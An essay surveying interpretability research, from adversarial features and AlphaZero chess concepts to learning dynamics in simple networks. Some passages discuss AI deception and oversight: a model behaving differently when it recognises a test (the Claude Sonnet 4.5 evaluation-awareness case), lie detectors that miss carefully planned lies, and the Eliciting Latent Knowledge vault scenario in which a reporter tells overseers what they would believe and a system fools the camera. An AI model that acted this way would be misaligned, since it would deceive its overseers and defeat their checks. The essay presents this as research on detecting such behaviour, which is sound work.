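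The team learned more by testing the method on practical tasks. If the features were meaningful, a classifier built from a few of them should handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary classifier, but it generally didn't. The features also worked poorly when researchers tried to use them to make a model forget things. They were better for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal or a model's ability to distinguish people it has information about from people it doesn't. The team concluded that the method was useful but had received more attention than it deserved.

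They also list reasons to doubt that anyone will soon reverse-engineer a large model completely. Networks can partly compensate for a component that a researcher switches off, which makes the results of these experiments hard to interpret. Newer models also write out long chains of reasoning and use tools, so there is far more to explain than one pass through the network. They think the ambitious work should continue as one bet among several, but they want its supporters to show that it helps with real tasks too.

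In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the larger goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. He thinks researchers have made plenty of progress towards it. He counts it as success when they find simpler circuits that still pass strict tests of faithfulness, including in his own team's work on networks with sparse circuits. One of his reasons for pursuing full understanding is that knowing the mechanism can make it much easier to work out what is going on.

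It isn't obvious what full understanding of a large model would mean. One reader of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* objected that if it means a person can answer any question about the model, it is unattainable, because models contain far too much detail about the world. Lillicrap and Kording made the same argument. The reader then considered a weaker goal, that someone could answer any particular question given plenty of time. That goal is more realistic and fairly similar to the pragmatic one, except that the pragmatic team choose their questions in advance.

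Some critics of the change object to choosing in advance because they think that scientists make their most important discoveries out of curiosity, and that Darwin couldn't have said beforehand what a theory of evolution would be good for. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* expresses the hope that ambitious work could produce guarantees, for example that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs, and asks what pragmatic work could offer instead. Nobody has yet produced such a guarantee for a large model.

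A measurable task can also mislead. Nanda's team give the example of a lie detector that works only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test full of such statements but fail on a model that planned its lies more carefully. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, adds that a tool that describes a model's activations in words may produce fabricated descriptions. Nanda's team recommend regularly checking whether the task still reflects the real problem, which requires some idea of how the two could differ.

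### When the question is the same

Some of the disagreement about understanding disappears once people say what they want to know. An engineer who wants a network that recognises mushrooms should start with the training recipe, as Lillicrap and Kording recommend. Someone who wants to know which coded messages a language model will tend to get wrong can use McCoy and colleagues' account of next-word prediction. Neither has to trace the circuit that adds 36 and 59, and the researchers who traced it weren't trying to answer those questions.

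But people can also give different answers to the same question. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a neural network, and the managers want to know how it will score people from the district once the factory reopens. One engineer who has studied its decisions thinks it has learned to give lower scores to people with insecure jobs. Another thinks it has learned to give lower scores to people from the district. While the factory was closed, most people in the district had insecure jobs, so both accounts fit the network's decisions about equally well. Residents' scores will improve as they find steady work if the first engineer is right, but not if the second is.

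The managers have asked a clear question and need to know which engineer is right, so it doesn't help to tell them that the right explanation depends on their question. In this case they can find out by testing the system on a made-up application from someone in the district with a steady job. Moving the coin in CoinRun was the same kind of test. Both tests work because somebody has thought of the rival explanation and can create a situation where the two explanations lead to different predictions.

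That is harder to do for the question about Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic wanted to know how the model would behave if it didn't think anyone was testing it. The 8% figure measures this only if subtracting the pattern removed the model's awareness of the test and changed little else that mattered. If it also made the model more careless, for example, some of the bad behaviour would be a side effect. Nanda's team say ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty of this kind of work. More tests of the same sort on the unaltered model wouldn't answer the question, because the model might recognise those as tests too.

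## The view that some learned concepts have no human equivalent

The bank's two engineers explained their network using familiar ideas (insecure work and an address). The network might instead have relied on a combination of details that nobody has had a reason to name, in which case neither engineer would have thought to test for it. If networks often learn such combinations, the conjecture that people can understand most of what matters about a network seems much less plausible.

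### Incommensurability

Fazi (2020) argues in *Beyond Human* that people's abstractions and those of deep learning are incommensurable. The term comes from Greek mathematics, where two lengths are incommensurable if no unit fits a whole number of times into both, as with the side and diagonal of a square. In 1962 the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend applied the idea to successive scientific theories, whose terms may divide up the world so differently that there is no common standard for comparing them.

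Fazi's example is a handwritten zero. A person might say that it looks like an upright oval, while a network detects complicated patterns of darker and lighter pixels that she thinks no person would or could have picked out. Burrell described a similar mismatch with the figure 8, but Fazi goes further by arguing that people can share an abstraction only if they have some experience in common, and that people and machines have none, so researchers who try to open the black box may find "nothing to translate".

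Kuhn's own view of incommensurability was milder. As Fazi reports, he distinguished translating a term from interpreting it. A short translation of a term with no equivalent loses some of its meaning, but a longer explanation can still make the term intelligible to speakers of the other language. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. No word in modern chemistry means the same, but a student can learn how those chemists used the word and why. Even the Greek lengths, the side and diagonal of a square, have an exact relation. The diagonal is √2 times the side, and anyone can calculate √2 to as many decimal places as they like.

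Fazi wants a more radical version, based on the lack of shared experience. But Nanda could state his network's method in school trigonometry even though the network had no experience of clocks. Similarly, AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess without seeing any human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations. AlphaZero may not use the information they found, but it would be odd to find so much of it if a lack of shared experience were enough to prevent AlphaZero's concepts from overlapping with human ones.

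The media theorist Shane Denson raises another objection, based on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who doubted that we could have grounds for calling something a system of concepts if we couldn't translate most of it. Fazi replies in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* that these models construct "a representational world within" and don't refer to the world outside. Her original article ends with an open question about what an explanation of these systems should aim to represent. The article gives a good reason not to assume that everything in a network has a human equivalent, but it doesn't prove that anything lacks one, which would take evidence about particular networks.

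### Predictive patterns that people do not see

Some of the best evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs, often photographs, altered so slightly that people notice no difference but a network misclassifies them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the alterations change patterns that people can't see but that help to classify ordinary photographs. Many researchers had previously treated adversarial examples as glitches.

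"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function *f* that gives each picture a number. Let *y* be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) over pictures *x* is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an opponent has made the most damaging small change to each picture. In an invented example, the shape of the ears averages 0.6, and small changes can lower that by at most 0.1. A faint texture averages 0.8 but falls by 1 under attack, to −0.2, so it then tends to indicate the wrong animal. The texture is useful but not robust. Ordinary training does not favor the ears for being robust, and the texture is the better guide to unaltered photographs.

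The researchers tested whether such features exist by building a training set that looks mislabelled. They changed each image's pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class they had chosen, and then labelled it as that class. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

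They made one version in which they chose each new label at random, so that what a person can see in a picture gives almost no clue to its label. In another version they always replaced a given class with the same wrong one. A person who learned from that version would learn to call dogs cats, and would then get the ordinary photographs wrong. The networks got many of them right:

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
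|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, same wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% is the more striking result, because everything a person could see in those pictures pointed the network towards the wrong answer. In the random version, a little information about visible features can leak into the labels, but Ilyas and colleagues cite a check showing that this explains only a small amount of the accuracy.

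The patterns also don't seem to be specific to one network, since an alteration that fools one classifier often fools others with different architectures. The researchers trained five architectures on a relabelled dataset made with one classifier. The architectures that learned most from it were also fooled most often by that classifier's adversarial examples, as one would expect if they were picking up the same features.

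*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features (2023)* disputes calling these patterns "features", arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal (2026)* distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for the second kind in a footnote. An adversarial example on its own is therefore weak evidence that a network has found something real. The relabelled training sets are better evidence, since a network couldn't learn to recognise ordinary photographs from another network's blind spots.

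Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks rely on features people can't perceive, people can't expect explanations that are both meaningful to them and faithful to the network. An explanation that mentioned only ears and tails, for example, would leave out part of what the network uses. Their remedy is to train networks in a way that discourages these features, which can make the networks less accurate.

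However, people can describe some patterns they can't see. Many flowers, for example, have ultraviolet markings that guide bees to the nectar. These are invisible to people, but botanists photograph them with special cameras and describe them. Perhaps someone could build a similar tool for the features in CIFAR-10. The experiment shows that people don't already have these concepts, but not whether they could acquire them.

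### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing new words for the concepts that networks learn. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to agree. In 2017, for instance, OpenAI found a unit in a language model whose activity followed the sentiment of a text fairly well, and called it a sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new word, as a reminder that what the unit tracks probably differs from human sentiment in ways that nobody has yet worked out.

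A good word is also neither too specific nor too general. No language needs a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, and a language whose only noun was "thing" would be useless. Hewitt and colleagues think a complete account of a network's circuits is too specific in the same way, while testing only its outputs reveals too little about how the network will behave in other situations.

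One objection is that a long enough description in existing words could replace a new word. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible for any concept, but reply that people who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would converse very slowly and have trouble coming up with "houseboat". This is a reasonable answer, but it makes their view much weaker than Fazi's. If a description is always available, a new word saves time and helps people think, but it doesn't let them say anything they couldn't say before.

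They tried the idea on Gemma, a language model from Google. They added a new word to its vocabulary and trained only the vector that represents that word, so the model behaves as before when the word is absent. One such word means roughly "varied". Asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always says 5 or 7, so it has only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number in 100 guesses, while random guessing would have a 69% chance in ten. With the new word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses became much more varied.

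That word carries a human idea into the model. Only one of their experiments uses a word to carry an idea from the model to people. Gemma scored its own answers to various requests, and the researchers trained a new word on the contrast between its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" the new word, Gemma wrote an effusive one. Asked for one that was "extremely not" the new word, it refused on the grounds that it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. On average, Gemma scored the "extremely" answers 3.8 out of 5 and the "extremely not" answers 3.2.

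So the word works, but the researchers learned from it that Gemma likes rich language and dislikes refusals, which they could say in plain English. A concept with no human equivalent would be a harder test. As Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean understanding it, and people would still have to learn what the word means. Children learn many of their first words from examples, and some evidence suggests that adults can learn a machine's concepts the same way.

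### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to chess champions

Kim also worked on a study of chess, which people have analysed for centuries and computers now play far better than anyone alive. The study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), looked for concepts that AlphaZero had learned and strong human players lacked.

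Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones that it had considered. They treated a concept as a vector *v* that separates the two at every move *t*:

*v* · *z*ₜ(preferred) ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ(worse)

Here *z*ₜ is the network's activations after move *t*, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Many vectors satisfy these conditions, so the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total absolute value, which tends to make most entries zero. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something.

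This gave them many candidates, including familiar ideas and ideas that applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually disagreed with the final version about the best move in positions involving the candidate concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only the candidates whose vectors they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of those remaining.

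Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described or named the concepts for them. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
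|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The champions went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, because the sample is tiny and some puzzles may have been harder than others. The champions may also have just learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions would have helped to distinguish this from learning the concepts.

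One of the puzzles illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further up the board, to provoke Black into pushing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's move had weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and go on bringing out other pieces. Strong players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination was new to them. The grandmaster called another of AlphaZero's plans for the same concept "not natural".

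The researchers tried to describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term and preventive aims. They warn that this description may not do it justice, and it would certainly be hard to play chess from. The champions seem to have learned something that nobody could state very well, much as people learn to recognise a friend's walk. This suggests that people can grasp a concept without having words for it. But it is weak evidence of how many concepts are out of reach, since the researchers selected ones that were easy to teach to another version of AlphaZero.

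### A missing quantity in particle physics

Physicists have been able to state exactly what one network had learned that they didn't already know. When protons collide at the Large Hadron Collider, they produce narrow sprays of particles called jets. Some jets come from a W boson, a heavy particle that breaks up into two streams, and others come from a single quark or gluon. Physicists had six standard quantities for telling these apart, but a network given images of the jets did slightly better than all six combined.

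Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2020), in *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, wanted to know what the six quantities had missed. They began with a large library of formulas called energy flow polynomials, which combine the energies of the particles in a jet with the angles between them. Then they searched it as follows:

1. Take pairs of jets, one from a W boson and one not. For each pair, check whether the network and the six quantities agree about which jet looks more like a W boson.
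2. Keep only the pairs on which they disagree.
3. Find the formula in the library that agrees with the network on as many of those pairs as possible.
4. Add it to the six, train a simple classifier on all seven, and repeat if a gap remains.

A formula and a network may score jets on completely different scales, and comparing only the order of the jets avoids this problem. If the network gives two jets scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and a formula gives them 12 and 7, the two agree because both rank the first jet higher.

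One formula was enough. Faucett and colleagues report that a seventh quantity, which physicists had not considered for this purpose, closed the gap, although a summary on the website of Thaler's institute says that it nearly did. The formula takes every set of three particles in the jet and combines their shares of the energy (*z*) with the three angles between them (θ):

sum over all *i*, *j*, *k* of (*z*ᵢ *z*ⱼ *z*ₖ)^κ × (θᵢⱼ θⱼₖ θᵢₖ)^β

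Physicists can learn something from the formula's exponents. *Learning to Identify Semi-Visible Jets (2022)* explains that in similar formulas, κ indicates whether low- or high-energy particles matter more, and β indicates whether narrow or wide angles do.

Choosing formulas by how well they matched the true origin of each jet, without using the network, worked much less well. A well-trained network is close to the best possible classifier, so it shows which jet in each pair the evidence favours. The true labels sometimes go against that evidence, because some jets happen to look like the other sort.

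This is the most successful of the translations, and it depended on a good library. Energy flow polynomials can express any quantity in a broad class that physicists consider well behaved, so the library could already express the missing idea, though nobody had thought to use it for this task. Faucett and colleagues know of no way to automate the choice of a library, and nobody has one for everyday images such as pictures of cats. They also matched only the network's decisions, so the network itself may not compute the seven quantities.

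### Training a translator

Building a library for every subject would take a very long time. It would be easier to train a second network to read the first one's activations and answer questions about them in English. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explained why even this is difficult in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety.

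"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI has a network that predicts what the vault's camera will show. To predict well, the network may have to represent what is happening in the vault, including things the camera can't see. The owners train a second network, called a reporter, to use those representations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They reward it for correct answers in cases where they know the answer themselves.

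They hope to get a reporter that translates what the first network represents. But they might get one that works out what a person watching the camera would believe, and says that:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Translator's answer | Answer based on what a person would believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it | An empty stand | No | No |
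| A thief takes it and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera | The diamond | No | Yes |

As long as the camera can be trusted, both reporters give the same answers, so training on those cases will not favour the translator. Adding cases like the photograph would make things worse if the owners were fooled, because they would mark the translator's correct answers as mistakes. The owners can stage some thefts and label those correctly, but a clever enough system might deceive the camera in ways nobody has thought of. The report describes several ways of favouring the translator, such as preferring simpler reporters, and how each might fail.

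Hewitt and colleagues suggest judging a new word by whether people can use it to get what they want, and they point out that anyone can check whether an answer is short or long. Similarly, the grandmasters in the chess study could look through AlphaZero's continuations and see where they led. The vault is harder because the owners need a translation most when they can't check it. This problem would remain even if every learned concept had a human equivalent. The first network may represent exactly what the English sentence "The diamond is gone" means, but it would still be difficult to get the reporter to output that sentence.

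### Explanations that nobody reads

The Alignment Research Center has since worked on an approach that doesn't require a translation. It aims to produce formal explanations of a network's behaviour that a computer can use, whether or not a person could read them.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, compare this to checking a proof. A computer can check a formal proof that is far too long for anyone to follow. But useful proofs about complicated systems are rarely possible, so the researchers want a program that estimates a quantity from weaker arguments. This program, which they call a heuristic estimator, would treat the parts of a problem as unrelated until it was given an argument that they are connected.

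Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. Without information about the digits, the best guess for each is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate for all 20 is 90. An argument that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5, and an argument that the second is 4 returns it to 90. Once the estimator has all 20 digits, it gives the correct total, 78. At each stage it should make the best use of the information it has, so it shouldn't be able to predict whether the next argument will raise or lower its estimate.

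One could also estimate how often a network makes a certain mistake in this way. The Center has proposed applying the method to cases like the vault. Suppose a computer has an explanation of why the first network predicts a picture of the diamond when the owners are sure that the diamond is there. If a thief later blocks the camera with a photograph, the network will predict the same picture for a different reason. The old explanation will no longer account for the prediction, and the computer can raise an alarm without representing diamonds or thieves in anything like human terms.

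So far the estimator is hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues define properties a good one should have, but also show that one way of making it accurate is computationally infeasible for a fairly simple type of problem. Even if someone builds one, it isn't clear that its users would understand the network. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, by checking far more cases than a person could. Mathematicians came to accept the theorem, but many complained that they still didn't know why it was true. Similarly, the owners of the vault could have good reason to trust the alarm, but if it went off they wouldn't know what had happened to the diamond.

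They would also still need to describe the task. The formal explanation doesn't have to mention a diamond, but somebody has to choose the cases that the computer explains, and the diamond must really be in the vault in those cases. If a photograph had been fooling the owners from the start, the computer would successfully explain the wrong thing, and the alarm would stay silent.

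## Whether the training description determines what is learned

The chess puzzles, the formula for jets and the alarm in the vault all start from a trained network whose contents nobody knows. Much of that work would be unnecessary if people could calculate from the training recipe what a network will learn. An email provider, for example, could work out before training that its filter would treat offers of money as suspicious. It could then derive the task description from the training description. But if the same recipe can produce networks that work differently, someone has to examine the particular trained network.

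The training description determines the result in a trivial sense, because anyone who repeats the training with the same random numbers should get the same network. Those numbers set the starting weights and the order of the examples, and a computer generates them from a number called the seed. Engineers pick the seed arbitrarily, and nobody thinks of it as part of a filter's design, so it is more useful to ask what stays the same when only the seed changes.

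Suppose that the spam filter's two words are now "prize" and "winner", and that in the training messages they always appear together. At every step the two weights then have the same gradient, so training changes their sum but never the difference between them. Here are three filters with different starting weights, all trained until the weights add up to 4:

| Starting weights ("prize", "winner") | Final weights | Probability of spam, both words | "prize" alone | "winner" alone |
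|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1 | 2, 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 3, −2.8 | 4.9, −0.9 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| −2.8, 3 | −0.9, 4.9 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.99 |

The three filters classify every training message the same way, but the second sends a message that says only "winner" to the inbox, while the other two send it to the spam folder. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that one training description is compatible with systems that behave differently on new inputs. If the starting weights are close to zero, the two words end up with nearly equal weights whatever the seed, so a person could predict how the filter will treat each word alone. If the starting weights are large, the outcome depends on the seed.

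### Learning the broadest distinctions first

The best case that the training description determines what is learned comes from deep linear networks, whose units only multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results. Simon and colleagues compare solvable settings like these to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physicists can solve exactly and use to build intuition. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives formulas for how such a network changes during training. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses them to explain how a network, and perhaps a child, learns to sort things into categories.

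In the later paper, the network receives an item and has to predict its properties. One example uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose an enlarged version has four properties that all the items share (such as growing), four that only the animals have (such as moving) and four that only the plants have (such as having roots). Each item also has one property of its own. The canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

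A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, breaks this table of items and properties into *modes*. Each mode pairs a similarity or difference among the items with the properties that go with it, and has a strength. In this example one can find the strengths by counting properties. The canary has nine properties, and shares eight of them with the salmon and four with each plant. These add up to 9 + 8 + 4 + 4 = 25, whose square root, 5, is the strength of the mode for what all four items have in common. Counting the plants as negative gives 9 + 8 − 4 − 4 = 9, whose square root, 3, is the strength of the mode that separates animals from plants. The mode that separates the canary from the salmon has a strength of only 1, because 9 − 8 = 1 and the square root of 1 is 1, and the mode that separates the oak from the rose has the same strength.

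If a network with two layers of weights starts with small weights, it learns each mode more or less independently of the others. In the simplest case, one weight in each layer carries the mode, and the product of the two, *a*, measures how much of the mode the network has learned. Because the weights multiply each other, the gradient for each is proportional to the other. If they start out equal, *a* changes at this rate:

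*T* × d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

Here *s* is the strength of the mode in the data, and *T* is a time constant that gets smaller as the learning rate increases. The mode grows slowly while *a* is tiny, speeds up, and then levels off as *a* approaches *s*. If *a* starts at *a*₀, its value at time *t* is:

*a*(*t*) = *s* e^(2*st*/*T*) / (e^(2*st*/*T*) − 1 + *s*/*a*₀)

With *a*₀ = 0.001 and *T* = 1, a mode of strength 3 reaches half its final size at *t* = 1.33, and a mode of strength 1 gets there only at *t* = 3.45. The network therefore separates animals from plants well before it separates the canary from the salmon. In between, it makes a mistake that nothing in its training data suggests:

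| Time | What all four share (5) | Animals v. plants (3) | Canary v. salmon (1) | Prediction for "a salmon flies" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.08 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

The correct prediction is 1 if an item has a property and 0 if it does not. At time 2 the network hardly distinguishes the two animals, and since only one of them can fly, it predicts about a half for flying for both. The error disappears once the network has learned the weaker mode. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to young children's belief that worms have bones, which the children can't have learned from seeing worms.

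Someone who knew the table of properties, the recipe and the architecture could have forecast this mistake, including roughly when it would be at its worst. The architecture matters because a linear network with one layer of weights computes the same kind of function, but each of its modes grows at a rate proportional to how far it is from its final size. All of them therefore reach half their final size at about *t* = 0.69, and the network never goes through a stage of predicting that salmon fly.

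The mathematics also covers categories that a network will fail to learn. Suppose a set of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties contains one category, whose members have each of its typical properties 60% of the time, while items outside the category have each of those properties 20% of the time. At these percentages, the network learns the category only if the number of members times the number of typical properties exceeds about 1,265, the square root of 1,000 × 1,600. A category with 40 members and 40 typical properties is above this threshold, since 40 × 40 is 1,600, but the network completely misses one with 30 of each, whose product is only 900.

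This is close to what the email provider wanted, because it uses only the training description to describe what a network will learn. But the calculation shows only that two items differ from two others. As with the coded spam filter, someone who can read the data has to identify this difference as "animals versus plants".

The derivation assumes a small learning rate and inputs that are uncorrelated with one another. The exact formula applies to special starting weights for which the modes don't interact, although Saxe and colleagues found in simulations that small random weights produce nearly the same curves. The most serious restriction is that the network is linear, so it can't learn even a rule such as "one or the other but not both". When the researchers trained a nonlinear network on the same data, it followed the formula reasonably well, but they warn that this is "likely to be problem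 dependent".

### Why addition leads to waves

No linear network can implement the clock method that Nanda found in a small Transformer. Many other methods would also have given the right answers, so theorists have tried to derive from the training description why training leads to this one.

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), Morwani, Edelman and colleagues asked which network has the largest worst-case margin for a fixed total size of weights. A network gives every possible answer a score, and its margin on a sum is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of a wrong one. The total size is fixed because scaling up the weights makes every margin bigger. By an existing theorem, when the training objective includes a penalty for large weights, the networks that minimise that objective approach the largest possible margin as the penalty shrinks towards zero.

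They then showed that this network must use waves. Any list of weights, one for each number, is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Each neuron (an internal unit of the network) has three such lists, for the first number, the second number and the answer. To find its contribution to the average margin, multiply the strengths of each frequency in the three lists, then add the results across frequencies. The limit on the size of the weights applies to the squares of the strengths. If all three lists use only the same frequency, the total is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, leaving aside constants. If they split equally between the same two frequencies, each strength falls to about 0.71 and the total is only 2 × 0.71³, or about 0.71, so a neuron contributes most by using a single frequency.

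Morwani and colleagues had to assume quite a lot to get this far:

- The network has one layer of neurons, each of which squares its input.
- It has at least four neurons for every nonzero number, which makes 448 for addition modulo 113.
- Its training data contain the entire addition table.
- The penalty adds up the cubes of the sizes of the neurons' weights, whereas engineers normally use squares.
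- Training finds the best network there is.

The theorem predicts that every neuron uses one frequency, that every possible frequency appears in at least one neuron, and that the starting points of the three waves fit together in a particular way. When Morwani and colleagues trained networks with squaring neurons and the unusual penalty, nearly every neuron had almost exactly one frequency, and the margin approached the value they had calculated. In a more ordinary network, with the usual penalty and neurons that replace negative values with zero, the main frequency typically accounted for about 90% of a neuron's power. They also constructed a network that gets every sum right without using single frequencies. It has a smaller margin, which they say is why training doesn't produce it.

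The same method works for a puzzle in which a network must determine whether an even or odd number of certain switches in a row are on, without being told which switches count. Morwani and colleagues proved that in the network with the largest margin, the neurons ignore the irrelevant switches and give the relevant ones equal weight. This result describes the network in terms of its task, and it follows from the training description.

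For modular addition, though, the theorem requires all 56 frequencies, and Nanda's Transformer used only five. This doesn't refute the theorem, since the Transformer had a different architecture and learned from 30% of the table. But the theorem explains only why a network would use waves, not why that network used those five frequencies.

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, tried to predict the order in which the waves appear. They assumed a two-layer network that starts with very small weights. At first no neuron has much effect on the output, so each one adjusts separately towards whatever pattern best matches the remaining error. Eventually one grows large enough to affect the output noticeably. The active neurons then adjust together until the loss stops falling, and the cycle repeats with the error that remains. This makes the loss curve look like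 a staircase. Applied to linear networks, the same procedure gives the familiar result that the network learns the strongest mode first.

For addition, Kunin and colleagues represented each number by a shifted copy of a single pattern. In one experiment with numbers from 0 to 19, the pattern combined three waves, with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. They predicted that the network would learn the strongest wave first, and that learning each wave would lower the loss by the square of its strength divided by 20. The loss should therefore start at about 6.56 and drop to 1.56, then 0.31, then 0. They also calculated a minimum wait before each drop. Other things being equal, halving a wave's strength makes its minimum wait eight times as long. Training followed the predicted sequence closely.

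The proof that the procedure matches gradient descent covers only one very simple kind of linear network, as the starting weights approach zero. The paper also acknowledges that real loss curves often don't look like staircases, and that the theory doesn't cover networks with more than two layers.

In the usual version of the task, each number is an arbitrary token. This is equivalent to a pattern in which all the frequencies are equally strong, so a "strongest first" rule doesn't determine which frequency comes first.

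According to He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, the random seed determines which frequency a neuron learns. The neuron's starting weights contain a little of every frequency. During training, one frequency grows exponentially faster than the others until it is the only one that matters. This is the frequency that happened to start out strong, with its input and output waves already close to lining up. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism.

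In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained networks of 512 neurons to add modulo 23. In every run, each neuron had a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies. Each neuron's output wave was always shifted by twice as much as its input wave. Addition requires this doubling, because if the waves for both numbers are shifted by 20 degrees, the wave for their sum is shifted by 40 degrees. Within each frequency, the neurons' shifts were spread evenly around the circle, so their errors cancelled when the network added up their outputs.

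He and colleagues criticise earlier derivations for relying on unusual objectives or on approximations that replace individual neurons with an average. Their own proofs mostly concern neurons that square their inputs, but their experiments used the more common kind of neuron. Researchers also still often assume small weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), another account of how networks learn this task, approximates the gradient near zero and acknowledges that this leaves out higher-order terms.

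These results suggest that the training recipe determines only part of what the network learns. Someone who knows the recipe can expect each neuron to end up with one frequency, but would have to look at the neuron's random starting weights to predict which one. In this case, the variation doesn't stop the network from getting the sums right.

It is less clear that anyone could do the same for a task that people don't already understand. These theorists knew, as Nanda did, that the data were an addition table, and they knew from his work that there were waves to explain. For more general tasks of this kind, where the network learns to combine elements of a mathematical group, Morwani and colleagues needed different tools. Mathematicians had already developed those tools for groups, but nobody has developed comparable mathematics for unwanted mail.

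### When the seed changes the behaviour

Unlike the addition networks, language models can differ from one another in ways that affect their answers. In 2020 Tom McCoy, who later led the cipher experiments on GPT-4, and two colleagues took 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, and trained each one further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only the random seed varied between copies, and their scores on ordinary test questions were nearly equal.

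The researchers then used sentences designed to test whether a model relies on shared words. "The nurse thanked the pilot" contains the same words as "The pilot thanked the nurse", but neither follows from the other. The copies performed very differently on questions like this. In the same year, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues reported similar differences in other kinds of system, including some for medical images, and established "underspecification" as the usual name for the problem.

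These results are consistent with the theorems about addition. Morwani and colleagues assumed that the network trains on the entire addition table, so there are no new sums on which two networks could disagree. The copies of BERT, however, had seen only a tiny fraction of possible sentence pairs. If tracking who thanked whom rarely improves predictions on the training pairs, a copy that tracks it and a copy that counts shared words do about equally well on them. The training levels of CoinRun likewise did not determine the agent's goal.

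The training data can also determine what a model learns. Biderman and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers varied the complexity of the sentences in a model's training text. The mix of simple and complex sentences determined whether the model learned a rule based on sentence structure or a shortcut based on surface features. Someone who had studied the data could therefore reasonably guess which one a model would learn, at least when the mix clearly favoured one.

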